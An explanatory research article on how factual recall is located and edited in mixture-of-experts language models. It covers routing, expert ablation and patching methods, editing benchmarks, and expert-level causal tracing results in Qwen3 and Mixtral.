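# Locating and editing facts in mixture-of-experts language models

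## How does a language model recall a fact, and what does a router change?

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained language model by altering a small part of its weights, without retraining the model. An editor might want a model to name a company's new chief executive, or to stop giving a wrong birthplace. Editors usually first find the part of the network on which the fact depends, then rewrite that part. Researchers developed both steps on dense models, which are transformers that pass every token (a word or a piece of a word) through the same feed-forward weights in each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer instead has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small learned function, called the router, sends each token through only a few of them.

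Most leading open models now use this second design. Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues write in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) that it dominates the current frontier because it lets developers add parameters without adding computation per token. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes an almost unanimous move to the design among leading Chinese models within a year. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, a newsletter article and so a weaker source, extends the claim to every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026.

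### A fact inside a dense model

Researchers who study model editing usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (France, capital, Paris). If a model has learned this fact, the prompt "The capital of France is" makes "Paris" a very probable next token.

The model starts by turning each token of the prompt into a vector. It then carries one vector per token position up through its layers, and this running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

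$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of attention, and $m^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions, which is how the vector at the final word "is" can come to contain information about France. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so its only input is the vector at that position.

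A feed-forward network uses its first weights and a nonlinear function to turn the incoming vector into a vector of activations $k$. It then multiplies $k$ by its last matrix $W$ to produce $v = Wk$. Researchers who edit models call $k$ the key and $v$ the value, and treat $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. At the position of "France", the key would represent the country, and the value would add some of its properties, perhaps including its capital, to the residual stream.

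The memory picture goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which applies it at a finer grain by treating each hidden unit of the network as a memory cell. The unit's incoming weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights are a value that favours certain next tokens. The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 cells in a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to read the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every sampled cell. Cells in lower layers mostly responded to shared wording, such as a common last word, while those in upper layers responded more often to topics, such as television shows.

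The evidence on the values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that actually followed the cell's strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of cases, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small share. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 cells in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every cell in it. Even in a dense model, then, a layer's output blends hundreds of contributions, and no single cell contains "Paris". The algebra of keys and values holds for any such network, but whether a particular fact sits in a particular layer has to be tested experimentally. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what these layers do.

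Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to settle this question for facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements under three conditions. The first was a normal run. In the second, they added noise to the subject's embeddings, which lowered the probability of the true object by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but copied one clean activation back in, which is called patching, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Patching the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 restored 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward contributions restored up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall a subject's properties at its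 last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then changed the last matrix of one such network by a rank-one update (the product of one column vector and one row vector), so that the subject's key returned a value for a false object. In 7,500 test cases, the false object became more probable than the true one on 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. Editing that network is therefore enough to replace the object, but this doesn't show that the original fact was stored only there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later challenged the use of such tracing to choose which layer to edit.

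### The mixture-of-experts layer, step by step

A mixture-of-experts layer leaves the residual stream and attention unchanged and replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ experts and a router. Let $u$ be the layer's input vector at one token position. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the computation as follows.

The router holds one learned vector $e_n$ for each expert and computes a score $s_n = u \cdot e_n$, which is high when $u$ points in the direction of $e_n$. It then selects the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores, where $k$ is a count, not the key. The other experts do not run for this token, which saves computation.

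Next the router turns the scores of the chosen experts into gate weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$g_n = \frac{\exp(s_n)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(s_j)} \quad \text{for } n \in S$$

*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's description of its open models, specifies this rule, a softmax over only the selected experts. According to *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), the router of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, selects the top experts and then rescales their weights. The two procedures give the same final weights if the weights before rescaling come from a softmax over all the experts.

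Each chosen expert is a complete feed-forward network with its own weights. It computes its own key from $u$,

$$k_n = (W^{up}_n u) \odot \sigma(W^{gate}_n u)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (The matrix $W^{gate}_n$ belongs to the expert and is separate from the router's gate weight $g_n$.) The expert's last matrix $W_n$ returns the value $W_n k_n$, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to the gate weights:

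$$v = \sum_{n \in S} g_n W_n k_n$$

- $v$ is the output that the layer adds to the residual stream at this token.
- $S$ is the set of experts that the router chose for this token.
- $g_n$ is the gate weight of expert $n$.
- $W_n$ is the last matrix of expert $n$, the part that plays the role of a memory.
- $k_n$ is the key that expert $n$ computed from the incoming vector.

In an invented example, a layer has four experts, $k$ is 2, and the scores at the token "France" are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The router picks experts 1 and 2 with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer outputs 0.73 times expert 1's value plus 0.27 times expert 2's. A different phrasing of the question shifts the scores to 0.9, 1.4, 1.6 and −1.0, and the router picks experts 3 and 2 with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Expert 1, which supplied most of the output before, now contributes nothing, although its matrix has not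 changed.

Some models add one or more shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices and whose output is added to that of the routed experts. *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), on a model with one shared and 64 routed experts per layer, bases the use of a single shared expert on the developers' scaling experiments. Models without a shared expert tended to do worse than models with one, and adding a second or third helped little. The Qwen team used shared experts in Qwen2.5 but dropped them in Qwen3, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Shared experts could be important for facts because each is in effect a small dense network inside the layer, and anything stored in it stays available whichever experts the router chooses.

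### Many memories in one layer

In a dense model, "The capital of France is" and "France's seat of government is the city of" pass through the same matrix $W$ in any given layer. They may produce different keys, but the layer has only one memory to search or edit. Maksimov and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts layer as a mixture of associative memories, and the input determines which of them the layer uses. The vector $u$ at "France" already contains information that attention has brought in from earlier words, so two phrasings of one question can produce different router scores and reach different experts.

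Routing complicates both stages of editing. Patching a clean output into the whole layer can still show that the layer matters for the fact, but it doesn't identify which expert is responsible, because the layer's output is a weighted sum over experts. Rewriting one matrix $W_n$ affects only the tokens for which the router selects expert $n$, and the gate weight scales the effect. According to Gu and colleagues, applying a dense method to every expert in a layer with 128 experts multiplies the resources needed by 128. They also point out that an edit changes the vectors that reach later layers, whose routers may then choose different experts. How often these problems occur and how much harm they do depend on the model.

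Seven open models recur in the experiments on facts.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Routed experts per token | Shared experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | none |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46 (the first is dense) | 128 | 8 | 1 |
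| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 |

Mixtral-8x7B, from the French company Mistral, is the oldest of them. Its developers replaced every feed-forward block with a mixture-of-experts layer, according to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024). OLMoE comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and code along with the weights. The model has 7 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token, according to *OLMoE* (2024). *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) lists OLMoE's layers and experts, and Qwen's model card lists those of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Mixtral's depth and the figures for Qwen1.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air come from the released model configurations.

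Models differ in how finely they divide a layer. In each Mixtral layer, the router can send a token to any of 28 pairs of experts. In each Qwen3-30B-A3B layer, it can choose from about 1.4 trillion sets of eight. Across all its layers, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, of which a single token uses 384. These experts are also small. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists their width, which is the length of each key, as 768, compared with 2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) cites the richer set of expert combinations as the advantage of many small experts over a few large ones. But a finding about where facts are stored in Mixtral, which has eight large experts per layer, may not apply to a layer with 256 small ones.

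### CounterFact, ZsRE and the three editing scores

Most editing experiments use one or both of two datasets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for their 2022 study, has 21,919 records, each with a false statement for the editor to insert. One record concerns Bing Videos, which belongs to Microsoft, and the edit is to make the model attribute it to Google. The record also contains two rewordings, one of them "J. Bing Videos is from", with a stray initial in front to vary the context. Then come ten prompts about neighbours, that is, other subjects with the same true object, such as "OneDrive is from" and "Mojang Studios is from". For these the answer should remain Microsoft. (France would make a poor CounterFact record, since no other country has Paris as its capital.)

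ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions. One record contains the question "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?", the prediction "Trinity College" and the replacement "University of Michigan". It also contains a rewording ("What university did Watts Humphrey take part in?") and an unrelated question about the actor who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*.

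Researchers compute three scores from such records. Efficacy is the edit's success on the edited prompt, generalization is its success on the rewordings, and edit specificity is the share of other prompts on which the model still behaves as it should. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both. On CounterFact's neighbour prompts, which test edit specificity, the true object must remain more probable than the new one. On ZsRE, the new answer must be the most probable output. This test is harder, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

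The ZsRE test for side effects is also weak. Its control questions cover a huge range of topics, whereas an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects. Meng and colleagues found that this makes the score insensitive to damage. On GPT-2 XL, every method they tried scored between 23 and 25, as did the unedited model.

Unedited models also score above zero. Gu and colleagues measured Qwen3-30B-A3B on CounterFact before any edit and obtained 13.30 for efficacy, 15.10 for generalization and 84.45 for edit specificity. They summarise the three scores by their arithmetic mean, which is 37.62 for the unedited model. Meng and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which drops more sharply when any one score is low and would be about 19.6 for the same model.

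## What does switching off or restoring one expert measure?

Researchers test whether a fact depends on a particular expert by removing the expert's contribution and measuring the damage, or by restoring it in a corrupted run and measuring the recovery. When an expert is removed, the other gate weights may stay the same or increase to compensate, and the router may or may not select a replacement. These choices can halve the measured damage or turn it into an improvement.

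### Three ways to remove an expert

Suppose that the router has chosen the set $S$ for a token and a researcher wants to remove expert $e$ from it.

Plain deletion drops the expert's term from the sum and changes nothing else in the layer:

$$v_{\text{plain}} = \sum_{n \in S,\ n \neq e} g_n W_n k_n$$

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) set one expert's output to zero at one token and record how much worse the model predicts the next token.

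Renormalised deletion also keeps the router's other choices, but scales their gate weights up until they sum to one again. If the original weights summed to one, this amounts to dividing by what is left:

$$v_{\text{renorm}} = \frac{v_{\text{plain}}}{1 - g_e}$$

Forced rerouting acts on the router instead. The researcher lowers the score of expert $e$ to the minimum in the layer, and the router picks its top $k$ again, so the next-ranked expert replaces $e$. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) deactivate experts this way in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. They warn that in Qwen3-30B-A3B the changed score slightly disturbs the balance among the chosen experts, because a softmax over all experts depends on every score. By their formula, however, the disturbance cancels when the router rescales the chosen weights to sum to one.

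An invented layer has four experts with router probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The router picks the first two and renormalises their weights to 0.625 and 0.375. The four experts' outputs would add 4, 1, 3 and 0 to the true answer's margin, or its lead over a false answer in logits (the scores the model gives candidate tokens before turning them into probabilities). The table shows the effect of removing expert 1.

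| Operation | Active experts and gate weights | Margin from the layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (0.625), 2 (0.375) | 2.875 | – |
| Plain deletion | 2 (0.375) | 0.375 | 2.5 |
| Renormalised deletion | 2 (1.0) | 1.0 | 1.875 |
| Forced rerouting | 2 (0.667), 3 (0.333) | 1.667 | 1.21 |

The loss of 2.5 equals expert 1's contribution in the original run, 0.625 times 4. Plain deletion is therefore a suitable way to measure how much the layer was using this expert.

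Renormalised deletion measures how much better the expert was than the other chosen experts. The loss in margin equals the expert's gate weight times the gap between its output and the weighted average of the others, here 0.625 × (4 − 1). If a layer's two chosen experts gave identical outputs, removing either one would leave the margin unchanged, however much the answer depended on the pair. The loss can also be negative. Removing expert 2 from the same layer lowers the margin by 0.375 under plain deletion but raises it by 1.125 under renormalised deletion, because expert 1 then receives all the weight.

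Forced rerouting measures how well the layer works without the expert. The margin loses the same 2.5 as before, then regains 1.0 from expert 3 and 0.29 from the larger weight on expert 2. If expert 3's contribution before weighting had been 6.6 instead of 3, the loss would have been almost zero, even though expert 1 supplied 2.5 of the original 2.875. A small loss under forced rerouting can therefore mean that the layer has a good substitute, and doesn't show that the removed expert contributed nothing.

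### The scale of the remaining weights

Some routers do not make their gate weights sum to one. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMoE among the models trained without this normalization. OLMoE's gate weights are the chosen experts' softmax probabilities, which sum to well below one. In such a model, forced rerouting can be done in two ways.

Without renormalisation, the invented layer would use gate weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and contribute 2.3. If experts 2 and 3 keep their probabilities of 0.3 and 0.15 after expert 1 is removed, the layer contributes 0.75, a loss of 1.55. If the researcher instead masks expert 1 before the softmax, the surviving probabilities double, and the loss is 0.8. In general, masking multiplies every surviving weight by $1/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the total probability of the removed experts.

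Ali and colleagues compared two gate scales after removing half the experts in each layer of four models. Accuracy over nine tasks was 1.7 to 4.7 points higher when the weights followed the convention used to train the router. Removing half the experts disrupts a model far more than removing one, so the size of this effect doesn't carry over to single-expert tests. Still, a reported loss is hard to interpret without knowing the gate scale.

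Evidence is mixed on whether to renormalise the remaining experts' weights when fewer than $k$ experts run. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B in which "zero experts", which contribute nothing, can fill some of a token's expert slots. Renormalising the weights of the remaining real experts consistently lowered accuracy, probably because it made the layer's output too large. Ali and colleagues cite a study by Chen and Yao (2026) that found the opposite: leaving out renormalisation was catastrophic. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model, which was fine-tuned with its zero experts in place, had adapted to smaller outputs.

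### When the rest of the model compensates

Plain deletion prevents substitution within the layer, but later layers still receive a changed vector, and their attention, experts and routers can all respond to it. "Fixed routing" therefore usually describes only the layer under test, unless the researcher also freezes every later router.

Engmann and colleagues measure how far deleting an expert moves the layer's output vector and how much it changes the loss on the next token. In OLMoE, the average distance grew 41-fold from the first layer to the last, and deletions in the last layer also affected predictions most. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the distance grew comparably, but the effect on predictions didn't become concentrated in the same way. A large change in the output vector alone is therefore poor evidence that the answer depends on an expert.

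They also deleted seven of OLMoE's eight active experts at once, again with no replacements. In the layers they tested from the first to the tenth, the mean loss rose by less than 0.083 nats, which corresponds to a fall of about 8% in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer it rose by 0.431 nats, or about 35%. The tokens came from ordinary Wikipedia text, where many predictions need no particular fact, and a mean can hide large increases on a few tokens. Rerouting within the layer can't explain the small increases in mean loss. Either those layers mattered little for most tokens, or the surviving expert and the rest of the network compensated for the deleted experts.

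*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested experts associated with particular concepts, such as religion words and the digits of clock times. On 64 prompts per concept, the researchers removed one such expert when the model had selected it naturally, and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert. They found no reliable extra drop and suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert. Saturation is another possible explanation for clock times, because the model already gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98%, and lowering the log-odds by one unit would reduce that only to about 99.95%.

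Bandarkar and colleagues looked for compensation in questions that the model had answered wrongly. They asked each question in many languages and used forced rerouting to remove a set of up to 25 experts per question. After the removal, GLM-4.5-Air answered correctly in 3.9% of the cases it had previously got wrong, and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 3.4%. Ordinary variation between runs was about 2%. They argue that the models sometimes reached the answer by a different route, and that this must also happen, undetected, in questions answered correctly both before and after the removal. If so, some experts whose removal left a correct answer unchanged would still be important.

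This is plausible, but the figures for randomly chosen experts were almost the same, at 3.9% and 3.2%. Disturbing a model that is uncertain about an answer will sometimes produce the right one by chance, so these gains alone don't show that the model has a second route to the fact.

### Restoring a layer and restoring an expert

Patching tests whether restoring an activation helps the model recover the true answer. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, first do a clean run on a CounterFact prompt such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and record the margin of the true answer, Virginia, over a false one, Milan. They then add noise to the subject and patch in an activation from the clean run, as Meng and colleagues did. Rescue is the margin after patching minus the margin in the noised run.

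A layer patch restores the layer's whole output, and an expert patch restores only one expert's part. Lu and colleagues define the contribution $c_e$ of expert $e$ as the layer's output minus its output under plain deletion. This equals $g_e W_e k_e$ if the router chose the expert, and zero if it didn't. The patch vector is the difference between the two runs,

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noised}),$$

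and they add it to the layer's output in the noised run. Its content depends on where the expert ran:

- If the expert ran in both runs, $\delta_e$ is the change in its weighted output, which mixes a changed gate weight with a changed key.
- If it ran only in the clean run, $\delta_e$ is its entire clean contribution.
- If it ran only in the noised run, $\delta_e$ is minus its noised contribution, so the patch takes away something that the noise brought in.
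- If it ran in neither, $\delta_e$ is zero.

In the second case, patching one expert can raise the layer's contribution above its clean value. Suppose that noise makes the router in the invented layer pick experts 2 and 3, with gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and outputs now worth 1 and 0.5. The noised layer contributes 0.8. The patch vectors for experts 1, 2 and 3 are worth 2.5, −0.225 and −0.2, and their sum of 2.075 equals the gap between the clean and noised layers. But patching expert 1 alone raises the layer's contribution to 3.3, compared with 2.875 in the clean run, because experts 2 and 3 keep their full weights from the noised run and the gate weights now sum to 1.625.

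An expert's rescue can therefore be larger than the whole layer's rescue. In a real model, the rescues of separate experts need not add up to the layer's rescue, because later layers respond nonlinearly. Lu and colleagues stress that their measure is conditional on the routing observed in each run, with no rerouting or renormalisation. A positive rescue shows that the expert's clean update can push a corrupted run towards the right answer. Testing whether the clean run would fail without that expert requires removing it from the clean run.

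### Scoring neurons by their direct effect

Models have far too many neurons to remove one at a time, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, estimate importance with a formula. Let $r$ be the vector that an expert's neuron (one of its hidden units) writes, $g$ the expert's gate weight, and $u$ the residual stream before the expert layer adds its output. The score for the correct token $t$ is

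$$I = \log p(t \mid u + g\,r) - \log p(t \mid u)$$

Each probability comes from converting the vector directly into next-token probabilities, as if no further layers followed. For example, if $u$ alone gives "Ottawa" a probability of 2% and adding $g\,r$ raises it to 3%, the score is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. Multiplying by the gate weight adapts a method for dense models to mixture-of-experts models, where the same neuron contributes less when the router gives its expert less weight. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) uses the same kind of score.

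The score takes little compute because it skips the rest of the model, but this is also its main weakness. An expert might write that Canada is a country, which directly adds little to the prediction of "Ottawa" but lets a later expert supply the capital. The first expert would score low even if the model could not recall the capital without it. Conversely, a high-scoring neuron may have no effect on the output because a later layer cancels what it wrote.

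The score also misses an expert's effect on later routers. Li and colleagues' interventions on an attention head show how strong such an effect can be. Suppressing one head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE lowered the average gate weight of the top four experts by 54% and the mean reciprocal rank by 29%. (Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking.) In a companion experiment, forcing an expert in layer 20 to run brought the mean reciprocal rank back to 85% of its original value, so part of the head's importance lay in which experts ran afterwards. An expert's output enters the same residual stream as the head's and could influence later routing in the same way.

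### The token tested and activations the model never meets

Each token position has its own set of active experts, so a result applies only to the positions where the researcher intervened. Lu and colleagues patch only the final position, where the model predicts the answer. If a mixture-of-experts model recalls facts at the subject's last token, as GPT-2 XL appears to, patching the final position could miss an expert that retrieves the capital at the word "France".

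Bandarkar and colleagues find candidate experts by averaging the gate weights over the whole sequence, without assuming when the model retrieves the fact. They then deactivate the candidates together. A failed answer therefore can't be traced to one position or one expert.

The result also depends on which tokens are tested. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) scores an expert by the average rise in loss when it is removed, using only difficult tokens for which the router had selected it. This separates the expert's effect on loss from how often the router selects it. But the score does not measure whether the expert would have helped on other tokens if the router had selected it.

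Removal and patching can also produce vectors that never arise in normal use, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple geometric setting, enough patches will always produce such vectors. For example, if the natural activations are all the points within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, then (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both natural. Replacing the second coordinate of the first point with that of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, 1.27 from the centre.

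Plain deletion carries this risk because it shrinks the layer's output. An expert patch can inflate the output, as in the example where the weights summed to 1.625. Bandarkar and colleagues prefer forced rerouting because it keeps the usual number of experts and the usual total weight, but the result then includes the substitute expert's effect.

Another remedy is to replace the expert's output with a typical value instead of zero. Ali and colleagues describe one such method, MoNE, which keeps the expert's place and gate weight but substitutes its average output, so the loss reflects only how the expert's output for this token differs from that average. Multiple-choice tests can understate the damage from this substitution. With a quarter of the experts replaced, three models kept 92–97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions but only 5–65% of their score on GSM8K, a set of school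 mathematics problems that require written solutions.

Even a successful patch can mislead. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier work in which patching part of an activation restored a behaviour through a parallel pathway that is dormant in normal runs. Other researchers dispute how common this is. The paper also cites evidence that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations. Stronger noise can therefore make a rescue harder to interpret, even if the rescue is larger.

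## When restoring a layer brings back a fact, is one expert responsible?

Lu and colleagues tested two models and got different results. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, one expert accounted for about half of its layer's rescue. In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert they selected did worse than the other experts active in the same layer, and the rescue came from the pair the router had chosen. They concluded in their June 2026 abstract that localization to a single expert depends on the model and the protocol. Their publication page lists the revised paper, which compares Mixtral's pair with other pairs, as part of the EMNLP 2026 programme.

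### Choosing a layer and an expert

The researchers shuffled the CounterFact records and went through them until they had 256 usable facts per model. The true and false objects each had to be a single token, so that a single next-token prediction could distinguish them. The true object's logit had to exceed the false one's by at least 1.0, to show that the model could already recall the fact. Adding noise to the subject had to reduce this margin by at least 0.5, to show that recall depended on the subject's name. Qwen3 reached 256 facts after 390 records and Mixtral after 581, so the two models were tested on different sets of facts.

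For each fact, the researchers drew noise once and added it to the subject's embeddings, with a standard deviation three times that of the embedding matrix. They then split the facts, using 128 for discovery and holding out the other 128 for testing.

On the discovery facts, they patched the clean output of each mixture-of-experts layer into the noised run, one layer at a time and only at the final position. Mean rescue was highest at layer 44 of 48 in Qwen3 and layer 19 of 32 in Mixtral. Within that layer, they considered only experts that the router had selected in at least 64 of the 128 clean runs, and chose the one with the highest mean rescue, which was expert 69 in Qwen3 and expert 6 in Mixtral.

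The threshold of 64 prevents an expert from ranking first because of chance results on one or two facts, but it also means the method can find only experts that help with many facts. Qwen3's router fills 1,024 expert slots over 128 facts, so at most 16 experts can reach the threshold. Mixtral's fills 256, so at most four can. An expert used only for facts about Virginia would never qualify, however much those facts depended on it.

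The researchers kept the layer and expert fixed for the held-out facts. They compared the chosen expert with other experts that the router selected for the same prompt in the same layer, three per fact in Qwen3 and one in Mixtral. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer rescue | +0.901 (0.752 to 1.053) | +0.457 (0.331 to 0.579) |
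| Facts for which the chosen expert was active in the clean run | 116 of 128 | 83 of 128 |
| Expert rescue | +0.463 (0.344 to 0.590) | +0.099 (0.018 to 0.175) |
| Expert rescue as a share of layer rescue | 51.4% (41% to 61%) | 21.6% (4% to 39%) |
| Expert specificity | +0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |

Layer 44 clearly stands out in Qwen3, where the next-best layer on the held-out facts, layer 42, had a rescue of +0.592. No single layer stands out this way in Mixtral. Layer 21 had a rescue of +0.496 on the held-out facts, slightly better than the chosen layer 19, which Lu and colleagues treat as part of a broader band in the middle of the model.

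All these effects are small compared with the damage from the noise. Expert 69's rescue of +0.463 multiplies the odds of the true object over the false one by about 1.6. The noise had lowered the margin by about 5.7 logits on average in Qwen3, which divides those odds by about 300. Expert 69 restored roughly 8% of what the noise had removed, which is half of the roughly 16% restored by the whole of layer 44.

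### Other explanations for expert 69's lead

Lu and colleagues tested whether expert 69 came out ahead simply because the router gave it a large gate weight. On the 116 facts where expert 69 was active, they compared it with the active expert whose gate weight was closest to its own. Expert 69 rescued +0.513 and the matched expert +0.054, so gate weight doesn't account for the difference.

That fits what Engmann and colleagues found when they removed experts from three models on ordinary text. At each of 200 tokens per layer, they compared the loss from deleting the active expert with the highest gate weight with the loss from deleting the one with the lowest. The highest-weighted expert mattered reliably more in only one of the 15 layers they tested, the last layer of OLMoE, where the effect was still small.

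A large patch vector can also move the margin more than a small one, so the researchers shortened the longer vector in each gate-matched pair to match the shorter one. Expert 69's lead fell from +0.459 to +0.188 (0.119 to 0.259). Patch size therefore seems to explain more than half of the advantage, although the researchers conclude that it doesn't explain it. The remaining lead is clearly above zero and must come from the direction of the vector.

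Another possibility is that expert 69 helps with any corrupted prompt, for example by making the model more confident, without supplying anything about the particular fact. If so, its patch from one fact should also help with another. When the researchers shuffled the patches among facts, the mean rescue was −0.032, compared with +0.463 for the matching patches. The mean difference, with every relation weighted equally, was +0.491 (0.256 to 0.753). The patch must therefore contain something that depends on the fact.

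To check the choice of expert 69, the researchers divided the relations into five groups, selected an expert using four groups, and tested it on the fifth, leaving out a different group each time. They selected expert 69 all five times, and its expert specificity on the omitted relations was +0.388 (0.297 to 0.484). A few relations with many facts therefore can't have determined the choice.

They also repeated the selection with five random splits and five thresholds, from 32 to 96 discovery facts, and selected expert 69 in all 25 combinations. This rules out an accident of the split, but it is weaker evidence than 25 independent tests because every combination reused the same 256 facts.

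In a larger run with looser filters, the researchers collected 512 facts per model and again identified layer 44 and expert 69. On 241 held-out facts from outside the original set, restoring the layer rescued +0.860. Expert specificity, computed from 130 comparisons, was +0.380 (interval 0.259 to 0.509), almost the same as before. Specificity for Mixtral's expert 6 was −0.128 (−0.280 to +0.014). The larger run therefore supports the claim that expert 6 is no better than its neighbours, but only weakly supports the claim that it is worse.

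The noise level is a common concern with this method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that random noise puts the model in conditions it didn't meet in training and could produce illusory results. Lu and colleagues varied the noise from one to four times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Expert 69's rescue rose from +0.098 to +0.478, but the damage also rose, from 1.3 to 6.0 logits, so the restored share stayed close to 8%. The result therefore doesn't depend on one noise setting, although all four settings used the same kind of noise.

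Even so, another active expert had a higher rescue than expert 69 on 62 of the 115 facts. Expert 69 ranked first on the other 53, and was in the top two on 74 in total. Choosing at random among the eight active experts would put it first on about 14.

### Places and genres

The average of +0.463 conceals large differences between relations. The table shows some of the relations in the Qwen3 test.

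| Relation | Held-out facts | Expert 69's rescue | Expert specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | 5 | +1.387 | +1.350 |
| Administrative location | 6 | +1.240 | +1.160 |
| Headquarters | 5 | +1.012 | +0.988 |
| Citizenship | 9 | +0.826 | +0.780 |
| Native language | 12 | +0.427 | +0.406 |
| Continent | 6 | +0.292 | +0.312 |
| Genre | 7 | +0.018 | 0.000 |
| Position played | 6 | +0.042 | −0.174 |

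The patch helped on all nine facts about citizenship. It did almost nothing on average for genre, and it helped on one fact in six for the position an athlete plays. With so few facts per relation, the order of the rows is uncertain, but most of the large effects occur where the answer is a place.

An expert that leans towards geography wouldn't be unusual in this model. *SAE Interprets MoE* breaks the output of each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B into about a million features, using a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few recognisable components). The researchers then read descriptions of the features each expert contributed to most. In layer 30, they found one expert whose top features were mostly about geography and weather, and others for Java and front-end web code. They didn't study layer 44, so this shows only that such specialisation exists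 elsewhere in the model.

Expert 69's average would probably be much lower on a dataset with more questions about genres, because CounterFact contains many questions about places. The variation by relation also suggests that the expert contributes to a broad class of answers. An editor looking for where the model stores one person's citizenship would want something much narrower.

### The pair in Mixtral

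Mixtral's router selects only two experts per token, so whenever expert 6 was active, the researchers compared it with the other selected expert. On those 83 facts, expert 6 trailed the other expert by 0.081, or by 0.062 when the researchers gave both patches the same length.

The gap over all 128 facts was −0.175, more than twice as large, because the average includes 45 facts for which the router had not chosen expert 6 in the clean run. The figures imply an average gap of about −0.35 on those facts, where an expert that mostly contributed nothing was being compared with one that had run. Much of the negative score therefore comes from facts where expert 6 was absent, and when it was present, it was only slightly less useful than its partner.

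Lu and colleagues then patched both experts from the clean run together. This rescued +0.461 (0.343 to 0.572), about as much as restoring the whole layer. They treat this as a check of the method, since restoring both should recover most of the layer's effect.

The clean pair rescued 0.303 more (0.217 to 0.385) than did, on average, eight pairs drawn at random from the 27 others that the layer's eight experts allow. This is an easy test of whether the particular pair mattered, because an expert that ran in neither the clean nor the noised run has a patch vector of zero. If the router chose the same two experts in both runs, 15 of the 27 other pairs would contain no expert that ran, and the other 12 would contain only one. If rescues also simply added up, the 27 pairs would average about 0.10, and the clean pair would lead by about 0.36. The observed lead is no larger than one would expect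 from two experts that each contribute something.

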